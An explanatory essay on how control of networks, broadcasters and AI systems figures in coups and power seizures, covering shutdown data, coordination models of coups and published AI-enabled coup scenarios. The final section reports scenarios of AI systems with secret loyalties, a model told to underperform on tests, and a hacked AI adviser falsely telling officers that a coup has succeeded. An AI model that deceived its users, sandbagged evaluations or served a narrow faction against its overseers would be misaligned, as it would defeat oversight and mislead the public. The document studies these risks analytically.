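# Control of information infrastructure in AI-enabled power seizure

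## What is information infrastructure, and what does controlling it mean?

Information infrastructure is the cables, networks, broadcasters, online platforms and AI systems through which people in a country learn things and communicate. Information control is the umbrella term for how governments use this infrastructure to shape what people know and say. They cut connections, block sites, delete posts, broadcast their own account of events and monitor who reads and writes what. People trying to take power do some of the same things. Coup plotters in the twentieth century often sent soldiers to seize radio stations. When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, one of its first acts was to cut the population's internet access (Feldstein 2022, *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing. How Should Citizens and Democracies Respond?*).

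The seizure of power in Myanmar was a coup, an illegal attempt by a small group, usually including soldiers or officials, to take over the government. In an executive coup, or self-coup, the person seizing unchecked power already holds office. Alberto Fujimori carried one out in Peru in 1992 when, as elected president, he closed Congress with the army's support. Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected government weakens the courts, the press and the bodies that run elections, often lawfully, and there may be no identifiable day on which a coup took place. Backsliding can also be reversed. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025), a yearly survey of state and public media, reclassified three large Polish outlets as independent after a change of government ended years of political capture.

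An AI-enabled power seizure would be a coup or executive coup in which AI systems do work that otherwise needs many willing people, such as soldiers, police, censors and clerks. People in those jobs can refuse, stall or leak, and published scenarios depend on the possibility that a small group could seize power without them.

### The layers and their owners

The research firm TeleGeography counts 596 submarine cable systems in service, which carry over 99% of intercontinental data. Private firms generally build, own and maintain them. Telecom carriers used to share the cost through consortia, and some still do, but a handful of content providers now use 74% of the world's international capacity and own cables themselves. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60 cables in which Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has a publicly known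 stake, up from 20 in 2017.

A government can restrict an undersea cable without owning it. The cable connects to the domestic network at a landing station on shore, where local police can reach the staff and equipment. Some countries also route international traffic through a central gateway. In Iran, the main gateway is run by the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, a state body that the country's operators depend on for their connections abroad.

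Network operators include access providers, which connect homes and phones, and transit providers, which carry traffic between those access networks and the rest of the world. *Identifying ASes of State-Owned Internet Operators* (Carisimo, Gamero-Garrido et al., 2021) found that 123 countries, 53% of the total, are majority owners of internet operators. Many of these companies are small, and state-owned networks account for 17% of the world's IP addresses (the numbers that identify connected devices), or 25% outside the United States, according to APNIC's *Identifying Autonomous Systems of state-owned Internet operators* (2022). The state provides at least 90% of the internet in Ethiopia, Cuba, Libya and Yemen, but 12% or less in Colombia, Turkey, Mongolia and Ecuador, on the measure in *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021).

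Keremoğlu, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Network topology facilitates internet traffic control in autocracies*, found that ownership of access networks is a weak guide to the type of regime. Uruguay, a democracy, and Cuba, a dictatorship, both have state monopolies. Ownership of transit networks is more revealing. Across 75 countries, the study found that state-owned transit carriers had much more influence over traffic than private ones in autocracies, but found no such gap in democracies. A transit carrier is a convenient place to monitor or interfere with traffic because it can serve many mobile and fixed networks at once and answers to other companies rather than to the public. Control of this layer can also change hands by force. After a complete outage in Russian-occupied Kherson on 30 April 2022, service returned a day later through Rostelecom, Russia's state-owned provider.

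These ownership figures probably understate what governments can do, as Keremoğlu and colleagues point out, because private operators work under the state's jurisdiction. Governments have broad legal powers over telecom companies and often cite national security when using them, according to Temple Law School's *Digital Darkness*. On 13 January 2026, for example, two days before a general election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered all mobile operators and internet providers to suspend public access from 6 pm. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026) quotes the regulator's reasons, which included "online misinformation" and "electoral fraud". The order went to the chief executives of the licensed companies, and outside measurements show traffic dropping at 6 pm. The two largest operators, MTN and Airtel, complied even though they reportedly lost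 more than $6 million in data revenue over the four days, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026).

Satellite internet doesn't depend on local cables and towers, but a government can still ask the provider to cut service. Starlink, the largest provider, disabled its Ugandan connections on 1 January after the regulator asked it to. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual shutdown report of the digital rights organisation Access Now, counts 14 cuts to satellite internet in seven countries during 2025, up from four the year before. Some authorities and armed forces seize the terminals or jam the signal instead.

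Broadcasters are an older layer and still a large one. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 48 markets, 52% of respondents used television for news, against 54% for social media and video networks and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Governments own or fund many broadcasters and often appoint the people who run them. Dragomir and Jasin classed 512 of the 606 outlets they surveyed in 170 countries as captured or controlled. Their survey covers only state and public outlets and private ones that governments have already captured, so this proportion doesn't apply to the world's media as a whole. The 53 captured private outlets depend on government contracts or advertising, so an official can influence their news without issuing an order.

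Private companies own the large social platforms, and in most countries those companies are foreign. A government can order the company to take material down, which works best where the company has staff or revenue to lose. It can also order network operators to block the platform, as Russia did to Facebook and Twitter in March 2022 and Brazil did to X in 2024. Some firms remove material without explicit instruction from the state. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the political science literature, cites a study of private Russian media firms that did this with advertisements carrying anti-regime messages.

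AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the newest layer, though relatively few people use them for news so far. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the same Reuters Institute survey, and that 1% of respondents called them their main source. Companies own the best-known assistants, and these can be controlled in similar ways to platforms. A government can press a company within its jurisdiction to change the assistant's answers, or have operators block the service.

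### Why concentrated networks are easier to cut

*How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (Schneier and Rosson, 2025) argues that a country's ability to shut down its internet depends a lot on how the network is built. A shutdown is easy if there is one mobile provider, or if only two fibre-optic cables reach the outside world. Each additional independent network is another organisation that has to carry out the order, and a single refusal leaves a connection open. Schneier and Rosson contrast this with the United States, where many overlapping networks would make a shutdown hard to enforce and 96 submarine cables come ashore. Egypt in 2011 was closer to the other extreme. Its internet providers were government licensees, and "a short series of phone calls" was enough to shut them down, according to an account reproduced in *Dictators Shutting Down the Internet* (Schneier, 2012).

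The best measurements come from Iran, which shut down its internet nationally from 8 to 25 January 2026 and again from 1 March to 26 May. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) counted the Iranian devices that internet-wide scans could detect from abroad. Between 7 and 16 January, the count fell by 98.7% on state telecom networks, 95.5% on commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. Companies acting independently would be unlikely to produce such similar drops, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka infer that the central gateway was silently discarding the traffic. The inference seems sound, although they measured from outside the country and could not observe the gateway directly. If it is right, the number of operators in a country matters little when they all depend on one gateway.

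Iran had also prepared by building the National Information Network, a domestic system that works without the global internet and keeps government and critical services running while the gateway is closed. A ruler who can cut off the public without cutting off the ministries can sustain a shutdown for much longer, and Iran's second shutdown lasted 86 days.

Dependence of this sort crosses borders. In 2025 a shutdown in Cameroon also disrupted connections in the Central African Republic, Rosson and Anthonio report.

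Counting cables or companies can still overstate how well a network is protected. Cables offer less protection if they land at the same few points. TeleGeography cites a British estimate that one ship sailing from Land's End towards Aberystwyth would cross about 20 cables. Having several operators helps only if some of them can refuse an order. In July 2026 the Indian government ordered Airtel, Reliance Jio and Vodafone Idea, three competing private companies, to suspend mobile internet around a protest site in central Delhi until 6 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, objected that nobody had published the order, although the Supreme Court requires publication. Cutting off one district for an afternoon is a far smaller task than a national blackout. But concentration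 mostly determines how many organisations have to obey, and a government with firm legal authority over all of them can impose a shutdown even when there are more of them.

### The forms of control

Talgatova divides the tools for controlling information into those that suppress it and those that produce it, with surveillance supporting both. The bluntest form of suppression is an internet shutdown, a deliberate disruption of internet access or of major communication platforms for a population or area. In September 2025, the Taliban government ordered a shutdown that left Afghanistan without internet for two days.

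Blocking makes chosen sites or apps unreachable while the rest of the network stays up. Uganda moved from a general shutdown to blocking within days. Once general access had returned after the January 2026 election, the regulator ordered operators to block Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and the block was still in force after 165 days, according to the Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda January 2026* (2026). Throttling slows a connection until it is of little use. Feldstein gives Jordan, Myanmar and Venezuela as examples and notes that throttling appeals to governments because users may decide the app is unreliable and never learn that anyone interfered. He counts throttling and platform blocking as kinds of shutdown, and Access Now's tally of 313 shutdowns in 2025 also includes platform blocks, so published counts of "shutdowns" cover much more than blackouts.

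Censorship removes, filters or hides particular content while the network stays up. Chinese censors, for instance, delete individual posts and, according to studies that Talgatova reviews, prioritize those linked to collective action. Propaganda supplies the ruler's preferred account of events and makes it hard to miss, as when Russian broadcasters presented the Wagner mercenaries who mutinied under Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2023 as terrorists and traitors.

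Surveillance means collecting information about what people say, read and plan. An official who obtains an internet provider's customer records, for example, can match a suspicious message to a household. In practice, surveillance overlaps with other forms of control. Iran restored internet access selectively after the January 2026 shutdown, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes the result as surveillance built into access itself, which outside measurements can hardly detect.

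### Moments and audiences

Information control might matter during a coup, during consolidation and during settled rule. A coup plays out over hours, while it is still unclear who will end up in charge. Consolidation is the months after a seizure in which the new ruler makes removal unlikely. Settled rule is everything after that, and may last decades. Myanmar's generals cut the internet at the start of their coup, then imposed blackouts at night and blocked platforms by day over the following months. By Feldstein's figures, the disruption totaled more than 12,000 hours by the end of 2021. His examples for settled rule are China, Iran and Turkmenistan, where the internet is permanently under tight restrictions.

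The starting position differs too. Plotters from outside the government have to persuade an operator's engineers to take instructions from people who do not yet hold office, but a president carrying out an executive coup already controls the regulator and can send operators the kind of letter that Ugandan operators received in January 2026.

Whose information is controlled matters as much as when. Officers and officials decide whether to carry out orders, and can remove a ruler from within. Organised opponents, such as parties, unions and protest networks, need to reach their members and agree on what to do. The wider public mostly needs to know what is happening and whether others intend to act. Talgatova makes a related distinction between threats from elites, which require an autocrat to have reliable knowledge of insiders' intentions, and threats from below, which require knowledge of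 the public's grievances.

Rulers treat these groups differently. *Why Tehran's Two-Tiered Internet Is So Dangerous* (Schneier, 2026) describes Iran's "white SIM cards", mobile lines for government officials, security forces and approved journalists that bypass the state's filters. The government filters the internet for everyone except the people whose loyalty it most needs. A measure can therefore work on one group and have no effect on another. A blackout that keeps protesters from finding each other will not necessarily stop a colonel with a military radio from changing sides. Similarly, a study of censorship in China, where the regime is well established, is weak evidence about how censorship would work on the first night of a coup.

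## Why would someone seizing power need to control what others know?

Coups usually involve little fighting. Most of the army has no part in the plot, and its officers have a few hours to decide whether to join, resist or stay in barracks. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. Each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what they will do, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. An officer who guesses wrong may end up in prison or lead his soldiers into a fight with other soldiers from the same army.

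Singh contrasted this with two older ideas. One, associated with Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, treats a coup as a battle that the side with more force and better tactics should win. The other treats it as an election among officers that the more popular side should win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had been caught up in coups, and most said they had backed the side they thought would win, with little regard to their politics. That is safer to tell an interviewer than that they believed in the coup, so the interviews probably understate conviction somewhat.

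### "Making a fact"

On this theory, plotters have to look as though they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact". In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he says the plotters first create doubt about whether the government is still in charge, then announce that they themselves are. They claim to have nearly the whole army behind them and dismiss any resistance as minor. The claim may be false when they make it, but it becomes true if enough officers believe it and side with the plotters.

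Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose a brigade commander gets a call telling him that the army has gone over to the plotters. Even if he believes it, he doesn't know whether the next brigade got the same call, or what its commander made of it. If he hears the news in a national broadcast, he knows that the other commanders are hearing it too, and that they know he is. Singh took the idea of common knowledge from the political scientist Michael Chwe.

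In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó used Twitter to urge the army to abandon the government. Singh told *Foreign Policy* that a tweet was a poor substitute for a broadcast, in answers reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*. An officer who saw Guaidó's post could not tell how many other officers had seen it, and had good reason to think few had, because following the account could get an officer into trouble with military intelligence. Even a viral post spreads more slowly than a broadcast, which matters because coups happen in hours.

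This argument applies to open feeds. A group chat that shows which commanders have read a message might create common knowledge better than television does, but only among the people the plotters dared to include.

### A cascade among ten units

The number of units that join a coup can depend heavily on one commander's doubts. Suppose an army has ten units, and each commander will join once a certain number of other units, the commander's threshold, have moved. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The unit with threshold 0 moves unprompted. The unit with threshold 1 sees this and joins, which is enough for the unit with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined.

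If the commander with a threshold of 2 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 3, the first two units would still move, but the coup would stop there because the other eight commanders all want to see at least three units out. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, so someone who knew the army's general mood but not the exact thresholds could not tell this army from the original one. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) notes that after 1989 the economist Timur Kuran and others used cascade models to explain how the communist governments of Eastern Europe could fall with no apparent change in political or economic conditions.

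Suppose the plotters in the stalled coup broadcast that three units have joined, when only two have. If the commanders believe it, both units with threshold 3 join. That makes four, so the unit with threshold 4 follows, then the unit with threshold 5, and so on until all ten have joined. The government can also use a false announcement to stop a coup. In the original army, where all ten units would have joined, if the commanders believe that the first unit has surrendered, the unit with threshold 1 stays in barracks, and so do the rest.

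A phone call to one commander would have been enough in this example, because the others would have seen him move. A broadcast matters more when officers can't see each other, or when waiting is dangerous because loyal forces may arrest whoever moves first. Each commander then has to predict what the others will do. The commander with threshold 4 joins if he knows that both commanders with threshold 3 have heard the announcement. The commander with threshold 5 has to know that the commander with threshold 4 knows this, and the commander with threshold 9 has to rely on a long chain of guesses about what the others know. If the announcement is common knowledge, none of them has to guess who knows about it, and they can all predict who will join, provided they also know roughly what each other's thresholds are.

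### What the record of coups shows

Singh tested his theory on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. By his count, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one attempt. He sorted the attempts by whether they were led from the top of the military (generals), the middle (majors and colonels) or the bottom (captains, sergeants and enlisted soldiers). Almost 70% of the attempts by generals succeeded, and lower-ranking leaders succeeded less often. Singh argues that generals have the authority and connections to make a coup look finished, while a captain has to convince soldiers who don't know him.

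*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar gap in 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and other officers in 29%. The study classified plotters by their place in politics instead of their rank, so Colonel Nasser's move against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954 counts as an insiders' coup because Nasser already sat on the ruling junta.

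The gap is too large to be explained by coding choices, but it is weak evidence that beliefs decide coups. Sutton (2016), in a review titled *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may also command more force, which would produce the same gap if coups were decided like battles. Sutton also doubts that officers always put avoiding bloodshed ahead of their own interests and politics. The other part of Singh's statistical case is that coups tend to fail where earlier coups failed. He reasons that a history of failure makes a new attempt look doomed. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz replies, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, that officers could just as easily blame those failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters.

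Singh's argument therefore depends heavily on his eight case studies, seven of which are from Ghana. Rabinowitz thinks one of the seven is evidence against him, because the plotters in 1967 controlled the messaging but still failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. She also suspects that legitimacy may come first, and that plotters gain access to a transmitter and find a receptive audience because the army has already given up on the government.

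Orbach objects that starting in 1950 excludes the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. In the two cases he has studied most closely, Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936, reverence for Hitler and for the emperor limited what soldiers would accept, whatever the plotters told them. The coordination account has some support from outside Ghana. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, applied it to four Turkish coups by officers acting without their superiors, one that succeeded in 1960 and three that failed, and found that it fitted well.

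Officers seem to care a great deal about what other officers will do. Singh's stronger claim, that this matters more than force or political belief, is still unsettled.

### The radio station today

In the 2016 preface to *Coup d'État*, half a century after the handbook first came out, Luttwak wrote that plotters could no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country might now have a dozen broadcasters. The internet means that a plotter also has to control more than the central television station in Luttwak's handbook. The Turkish plotters of July 2016 took over the state broadcaster, but their coup failed.

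Fragmented media are more of a problem for the plotters' method than for the theory that officers need to know what other officers believe. If the theory still holds, plotters will find it harder to tell all the officers at once, and the officers will probably hear the government's denial within minutes. Orbach concludes that each side in a modern coup has to compete to be believed and assume it can't silence the other. Plotters might use AI to fake signs that a coup has already succeeded, but the fakes would also have to compete with the government's account.

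Cutting off the network might stop a denial of the plotters' victory from spreading, but it doesn't tell anyone that they have won. An officer whose phone has gone dead knows only that something is wrong, so the plotters still need a channel of their own that he will trust.

### When citizens have to decide

Citizens who want to be rid of a ruler have a coordination problem too, since each wants to act only if enough others will. Economists study this problem with a simple regime-change game. The regime's strength, θ (theta), is scaled so that the regime falls if the share of citizens in revolt is greater than θ. A citizen who joins the revolt gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, while one who stays at home gets 0. Here c, between 0 and 1, is the downside of joining, such as the risk of arrest, relative to the benefit of having taken part in a successful revolt.

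If everyone knew θ exactly, a regime with a strength between 0 and 1 could go either way. It would fall if everyone expected a revolt and survive if nobody did. The more realistic version gives each citizen a private and slightly inaccurate impression of θ. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before getting these impressions nobody thinks one value of θ likelier than another. In equilibrium, citizens join if their impression is below some cut-off x\*, and regimes fall if their strength is below some cut-off θ\*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, two equations fix the cut-offs:

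Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = c

Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top equation describes a citizen whose impression is x\*. She puts the chance of the regime falling at c, so she is indifferent between joining and staying home. The bottom equation describes a regime whose strength is exactly at the threshold θ\*, where it equals the share of citizens with impressions below x\*. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the two left-hand sides add to 1, which gives θ\* = 1 − c.

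If the cost of revolting, c, is 0.6, the regime falls if its strength is below 0.4. If c is 0.8, it falls only if its strength is below 0.2. A regime that a revolt by just over 30% of citizens could bring down would therefore fall when c is 0.6 but survive when c is 0.8, even though every citizen in the model wants it gone. The size of the errors in citizens' private information doesn't affect these cut-offs, so making that information more accurate would not help them. Committed activists would help, because they raise the cut-off. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) adds a group that always revolts, and a group of 10% raises the cut-off at c = 0.6 from 0.4 to 0.46.

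The formula depends on strong assumptions. Everyone has the same amount to lose by revolting, dislikes the regime equally, and decides once, at the same moment, and their errors are independent. People who stay at home also gain nothing from a successful revolt, though in reality they would get the new government too. Edmond allows for this temptation to let others take the risk, but has to assume that taking part brings enough extra benefit, including avoiding shame, to outweigh it.

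The game also has no broadcasts. If citizens also receive a public signal that is accurate enough, the self-fulfilling outcomes become possible again, because people can coordinate on information that each knows the others have heard. Public information has an outsized effect in most models of this kind. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, find that the effect is even larger when the regime's supporters also have to coordinate with each other.

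### Propaganda aimed at people who expect it

Edmond shows that propaganda can work even when citizens know that their government exaggerates its strength and so have reason to discount what they hear. In his model, the regime can spend resources to bias what the media report, and citizens are rational and know that this is happening. Their impressions centre on θ + a, where θ is the regime's true strength and a is the amount of bias.

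Citizens still can't fully correct for the bias, because its size depends on the regime's strength, θ, which is what they are trying to find out. They also can't pool what they have heard. One person with very accurate information, deciding for everyone, could work back from the message to the truth and would overthrow every regime with a strength below 1.

Bias helps the regime most when people's impressions are precise, because precise impressions cluster tightly and a small shift carries many people past the cut-off. Take c = 0.6 again, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose that biasing impressions by 0.1 is as bad for the regime as another 10% of citizens revolting. Solving Edmond's equations for this case gives a cut-off of about 0.25, down from 0.4. A regime with a strength of 0.25 makes itself look like one with a strength of 0.45, and only about 5% of citizens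 revolt. Regimes with strengths between 0.25 and 0.45 all give the same impression, so citizens can't tell them apart. As impressions become even more precise, the cut-off falls towards 0, where every regime that could survive does survive.

Propaganda can backfire when people have only a vague impression of how strong a regime is. Edmond finds that if each extra bit of bias also takes more resources than the last, some regimes fall that would have survived if they had been able to commit to honesty.

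New media usually change both how much information people get and how far the regime can bend it. These changes can suit the regime. In Edmond's example, Nazi Germany heavily subsidized radios, which gave people more information from outlets that followed the regime's line. When the regime benefits from more information, Edmond's 2011 model implies that a given percentage increase in reliability hurts it exactly twice as much as the same increase in quantity helps it. In the version published in 2013, he concludes that adding more sources makes a regime easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling them, so that the regime can bias many outlets for little more than the cost of biasing one.

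Edmond's main model has no organised opposition trying to change people's minds. Lukyanov and Makhmudova include one, and find that a regime close to collapse stops spending on propaganda while its opponents keep spending. But their citizens take everything they hear at face value, so the result doesn't test Edmond's claim about rational citizens.

### Why a ruler might want freer media

A ruler who fears his own officers may be better off with an informed public, even if he is able to control what people know. Elite coups are the most common way for non-democratic leaders to lose office, ahead of public revolts, according to research cited in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin).

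In the model, a ruler is either good or bad for citizens, and he decides how free the media will be before he knows which. Free media report the truth about him, while controlled media report nothing. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. Citizens can protest against the ruler if there has been no coup, or against the officer if there has.

Protest is risky, and inaction favours whoever holds power. A ruler with no disloyal officers therefore prefers an uninformed public. But if a disloyal officer takes power in a coup, the ousted ruler needs people to take risks to restore him, and they will do so only if they have some reason to think he is worth it. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet public learned of it after the new leaders were in place.

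In the paper's illustrative example, citizens think there is a 40% chance that the ruler is bad. If he has no officer to fear, he is certain to survive when he controls the media and has an 80% chance when the media are free. If he faces a disloyal officer, free media are safer for him. Under controlled media, the officer attempts a coup, and protests restore the ruler only 10% of the time. Under free media, the ruler survives 60% of the time, because the officer doesn't dare to move against a ruler whom the public knows to be good. His chance of survival would rise to 86% if the press always carried good news and suppressed bad news about 64% of the time.

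If citizens are already confident in the ruler, the officer won't risk a coup, and the ruler again prefers controlled media. But if the officer knows more about the ruler than the public does, citizens treat a coup as evidence against the ruler. The ruler then does best with completely free media, whatever citizens thought of him beforehand.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the ruler commits to a media policy in advance and can't suppress a damaging report when it arrives. Real autocrats can suppress such reports, and citizens know it, so they may not believe good news. The model is more useful for explaining what an insider plotting a coup would want, which is a public with no strong reason to defend the current ruler.

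### Force, money and loyalty

These models leave out much of what decides real seizures of power. In the basic regime-change game, θ represents police, weapons and everything else that makes a regime hard to overthrow, and it stays fixed while people decide what to do. But a government can end a cascade by arresting the first units to move, whatever the other commanders believe. Singh's theory also assumes that a coup's force consists of people who choose sides, which is why their beliefs matter so much in it.

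The models can represent money as a change in costs or payoffs, but a bribed general or a well-paid presidential guard may stay loyal for reasons unrelated to who is winning. Tyson and Smith partly address this by adding supporters who can stand by the regime or desert it. In their model, repression and buying support are substitutes because each encourages supporters to stay and discourages opponents from acting. They also find that a ruler can't secure his supporters just by telling them that the regime is strong. Supporters care what opponents believe, so he has to convince the opponents too. This suggests a limit to arrangements like Iran's unfiltered phone lines for officials, which keep insiders informed but may also let them learn that the public is no longer afraid.

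Loyalty limits what a false announcement can achieve in the ten-unit example. Suppose the commander with threshold 2 is the president's brother and will never join. The coup stops at two units, as it did when he was merely cautious. But now, if the plotters announce that three units have joined and are believed, only one more joins, the unit with threshold 3. If they announce five instead, the total reaches five. To bring out all nine of the other units, they would have to convince everyone that nine had joined, and they would still have to fight the president's brother.

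## What part does information control play in scenarios of AI-enabled power seizure?

In the ten-unit example, the president's brother can stop a coup because his soldiers obey him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest published account of what would happen if AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed someone else. Its premise is that even dictators depend on other people, because armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers. Any of these people can refuse an order or carry it out badly, which limits what a ruler can do. AI that could do all of their work would remove that limit.

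Dependence on supporters also affects what a ruler can openly ask for. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders centralising power normally have to offer an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind. A leader who had obedient software instead of officials would have less need for one. His starkest example is the US armed forces, whose members strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. A president planning a coup could expect little help from them. Robots that replaced them would have whatever loyalties their builders gave them, and Davidson thinks current law might allow the builders to make the robots follow the president alone.

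The AI in these scenarios would outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. According to an April 2025 paper, these abilities were far beyond the systems of the time, but many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. The leaders of an institution might openly have its AI systems built to obey them personally. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, might give AI systems a secret loyalty that the army or government using them couldn't detect. And a few people might have sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else's. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, thinks that openly loyal robots could be enough for a coup on their own. He is much less sure that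 exclusive access would be enough, and expects that a leader who had it would mainly use it to get loyal AI into the army and the government.

### Where information control comes in

Much of Forethought's report is about seizing power by force. It describes four ways to do this with military AI: robots designed to obey one commander, robots with a secret loyalty, hacked robots, and a private army that AI designs and builds in secret. All four give the plotter weapons that work without any soldier's consent.

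Even then, the plotter may not need most of the army. Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force obeying the plotter would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Singh's officers stand aside because they think the coup will succeed, but these robots would stand aside because of how their developers had told them to handle conflicting orders, so the plotter would need legal confusion more than a convincing broadcast.

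Information control matters more in the report's scenarios of conventional coups and backsliding. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI workers would remove that shortage. The authors expect loyal AI in government to make surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents easier. Loyal AI would also replace employees who might refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. The authors are especially concerned about this in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

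AI could also help plotters keep their preparations secret. Building a private army today takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice. If AI systems did the design and manufacturing, there might be no human workers to raise the alarm. The head of an AI company could also hide how capable its best model was, even instructing a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. Counts of shutdowns or deleted posts would miss this form of information control, because the people who might have spoken out never learn what is happening.

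Two other uses of information control would come during the coup itself, and both draw on Singh's theory. Plotters with exceptional hacking ability could break into military communications and make their success look inevitable. If officers had come to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy recommend the coup at the same time.

### Two scenarios, step by step

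Forethought's report illustrates these ideas with short fictional scenarios. The table breaks down the two that involve conventional coups.

| Scenario | Step | What the step mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Executive coup | The head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Law |
| | He gains sole access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis | Official authority |
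| | His party wins landslide victories through finely tuned messages and influence campaigns | Information control |
| | He uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents | Information control and law |
| | He launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a foreign power gets the blame, and he invokes emergency powers | Force, deception and law |
| | He replaces the legislature with a body of his own, and meets no meaningful opposition | Influence over public opinion, and the earlier removal of legal checks |
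| Military coup | Most military personnel use the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals | Ordinary preference |
| | Officers who distrust the civilian government hack the adviser | Hacking |
| | The adviser tells all personnel at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded | Information control |
| | The officers secure key government buildings and set up an interim government | Force |

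Information control in both scenarios consists of persuasion, surveillance and false reports. Neither scenario includes an internet shutdown, a blocked website or a deleted post, so evidence about shutdowns and censorship bears on them only indirectly, by showing how much rulers gain from controlling information.

In the executive coup, a lot depends on the elections. Davidson's evidence on persuasion includes an experiment in which AI-written comments on a Reddit forum were more persuasive than nearly all human ones, though he was recalling the results from memory. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that she doubted such results would carry over to real campaigns, because rival parties would be using the same tools and voters have limited attention. The scenario avoids the first objection by giving one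 man sole use of the best AI, but the objection about attention still applies.

The ending also leaves out the police and the army. Fujimori had the army's support when he dissolved the legislature. A leader without that support risks police or soldiers siding with the legislators, even after a landslide victory.

The AI adviser in the military coup would share some of the radio station's advantages. If officers knew that nearly all their colleagues used the same system, its announcement would be close to common knowledge. Unlike a radio, the adviser could also respond to an officer's doubts, and the plotters might learn from officers' questions who was thinking of resisting.

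But officers would have to believe the adviser over everything else they heard. The defence minister could still telephone them or appear on television. Some personnel in the scenario use other advisers, which would presumably have no information about a coup. A commander who got a message from his software that the government had fallen might well ring a neighbouring brigade before acting. The scenario is most plausible if the plotters can also interfere with the telephones, or if events move so quickly that nobody checks.

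Hacking is the step closest to what AI can already do. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release, after finding that it could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. The company limited access to its own staff and a few customers, then extended it to firms that run important infrastructure so they could fix their systems. This gave defenders a head start, but it also meant that a private company decided who got one and that, for a while, a few people had a capability everyone else lacked.

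### Scenarios without a coup

Information control plays a much larger part in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Hadshar wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The profile shares an author with Forethought's report, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent support.

The profile describes a fictional company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, fearing China, brings all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. People who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments in its favour, usually from models that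 Apex or Paradox built. By 2035, briefings, news analysis and personal advice all pass through systems that the executives control, and they could seize power outright but have no need to.

This is a stronger version of the single-adviser scenario because it lasts for years and doesn't require anyone to believe a sudden, checkable lie. The president gets one slanted forecast, and a citizen gets one slanted answer about a merger. But the profile's analysis is more cautious than its story. It describes interference with people's understanding as the least studied route to concentrated power, and as unlikely to be enough without economic dominance or an outright power grab. It also treats the effectiveness of manipulation as uncertain, since people may already be fairly good at resisting it.

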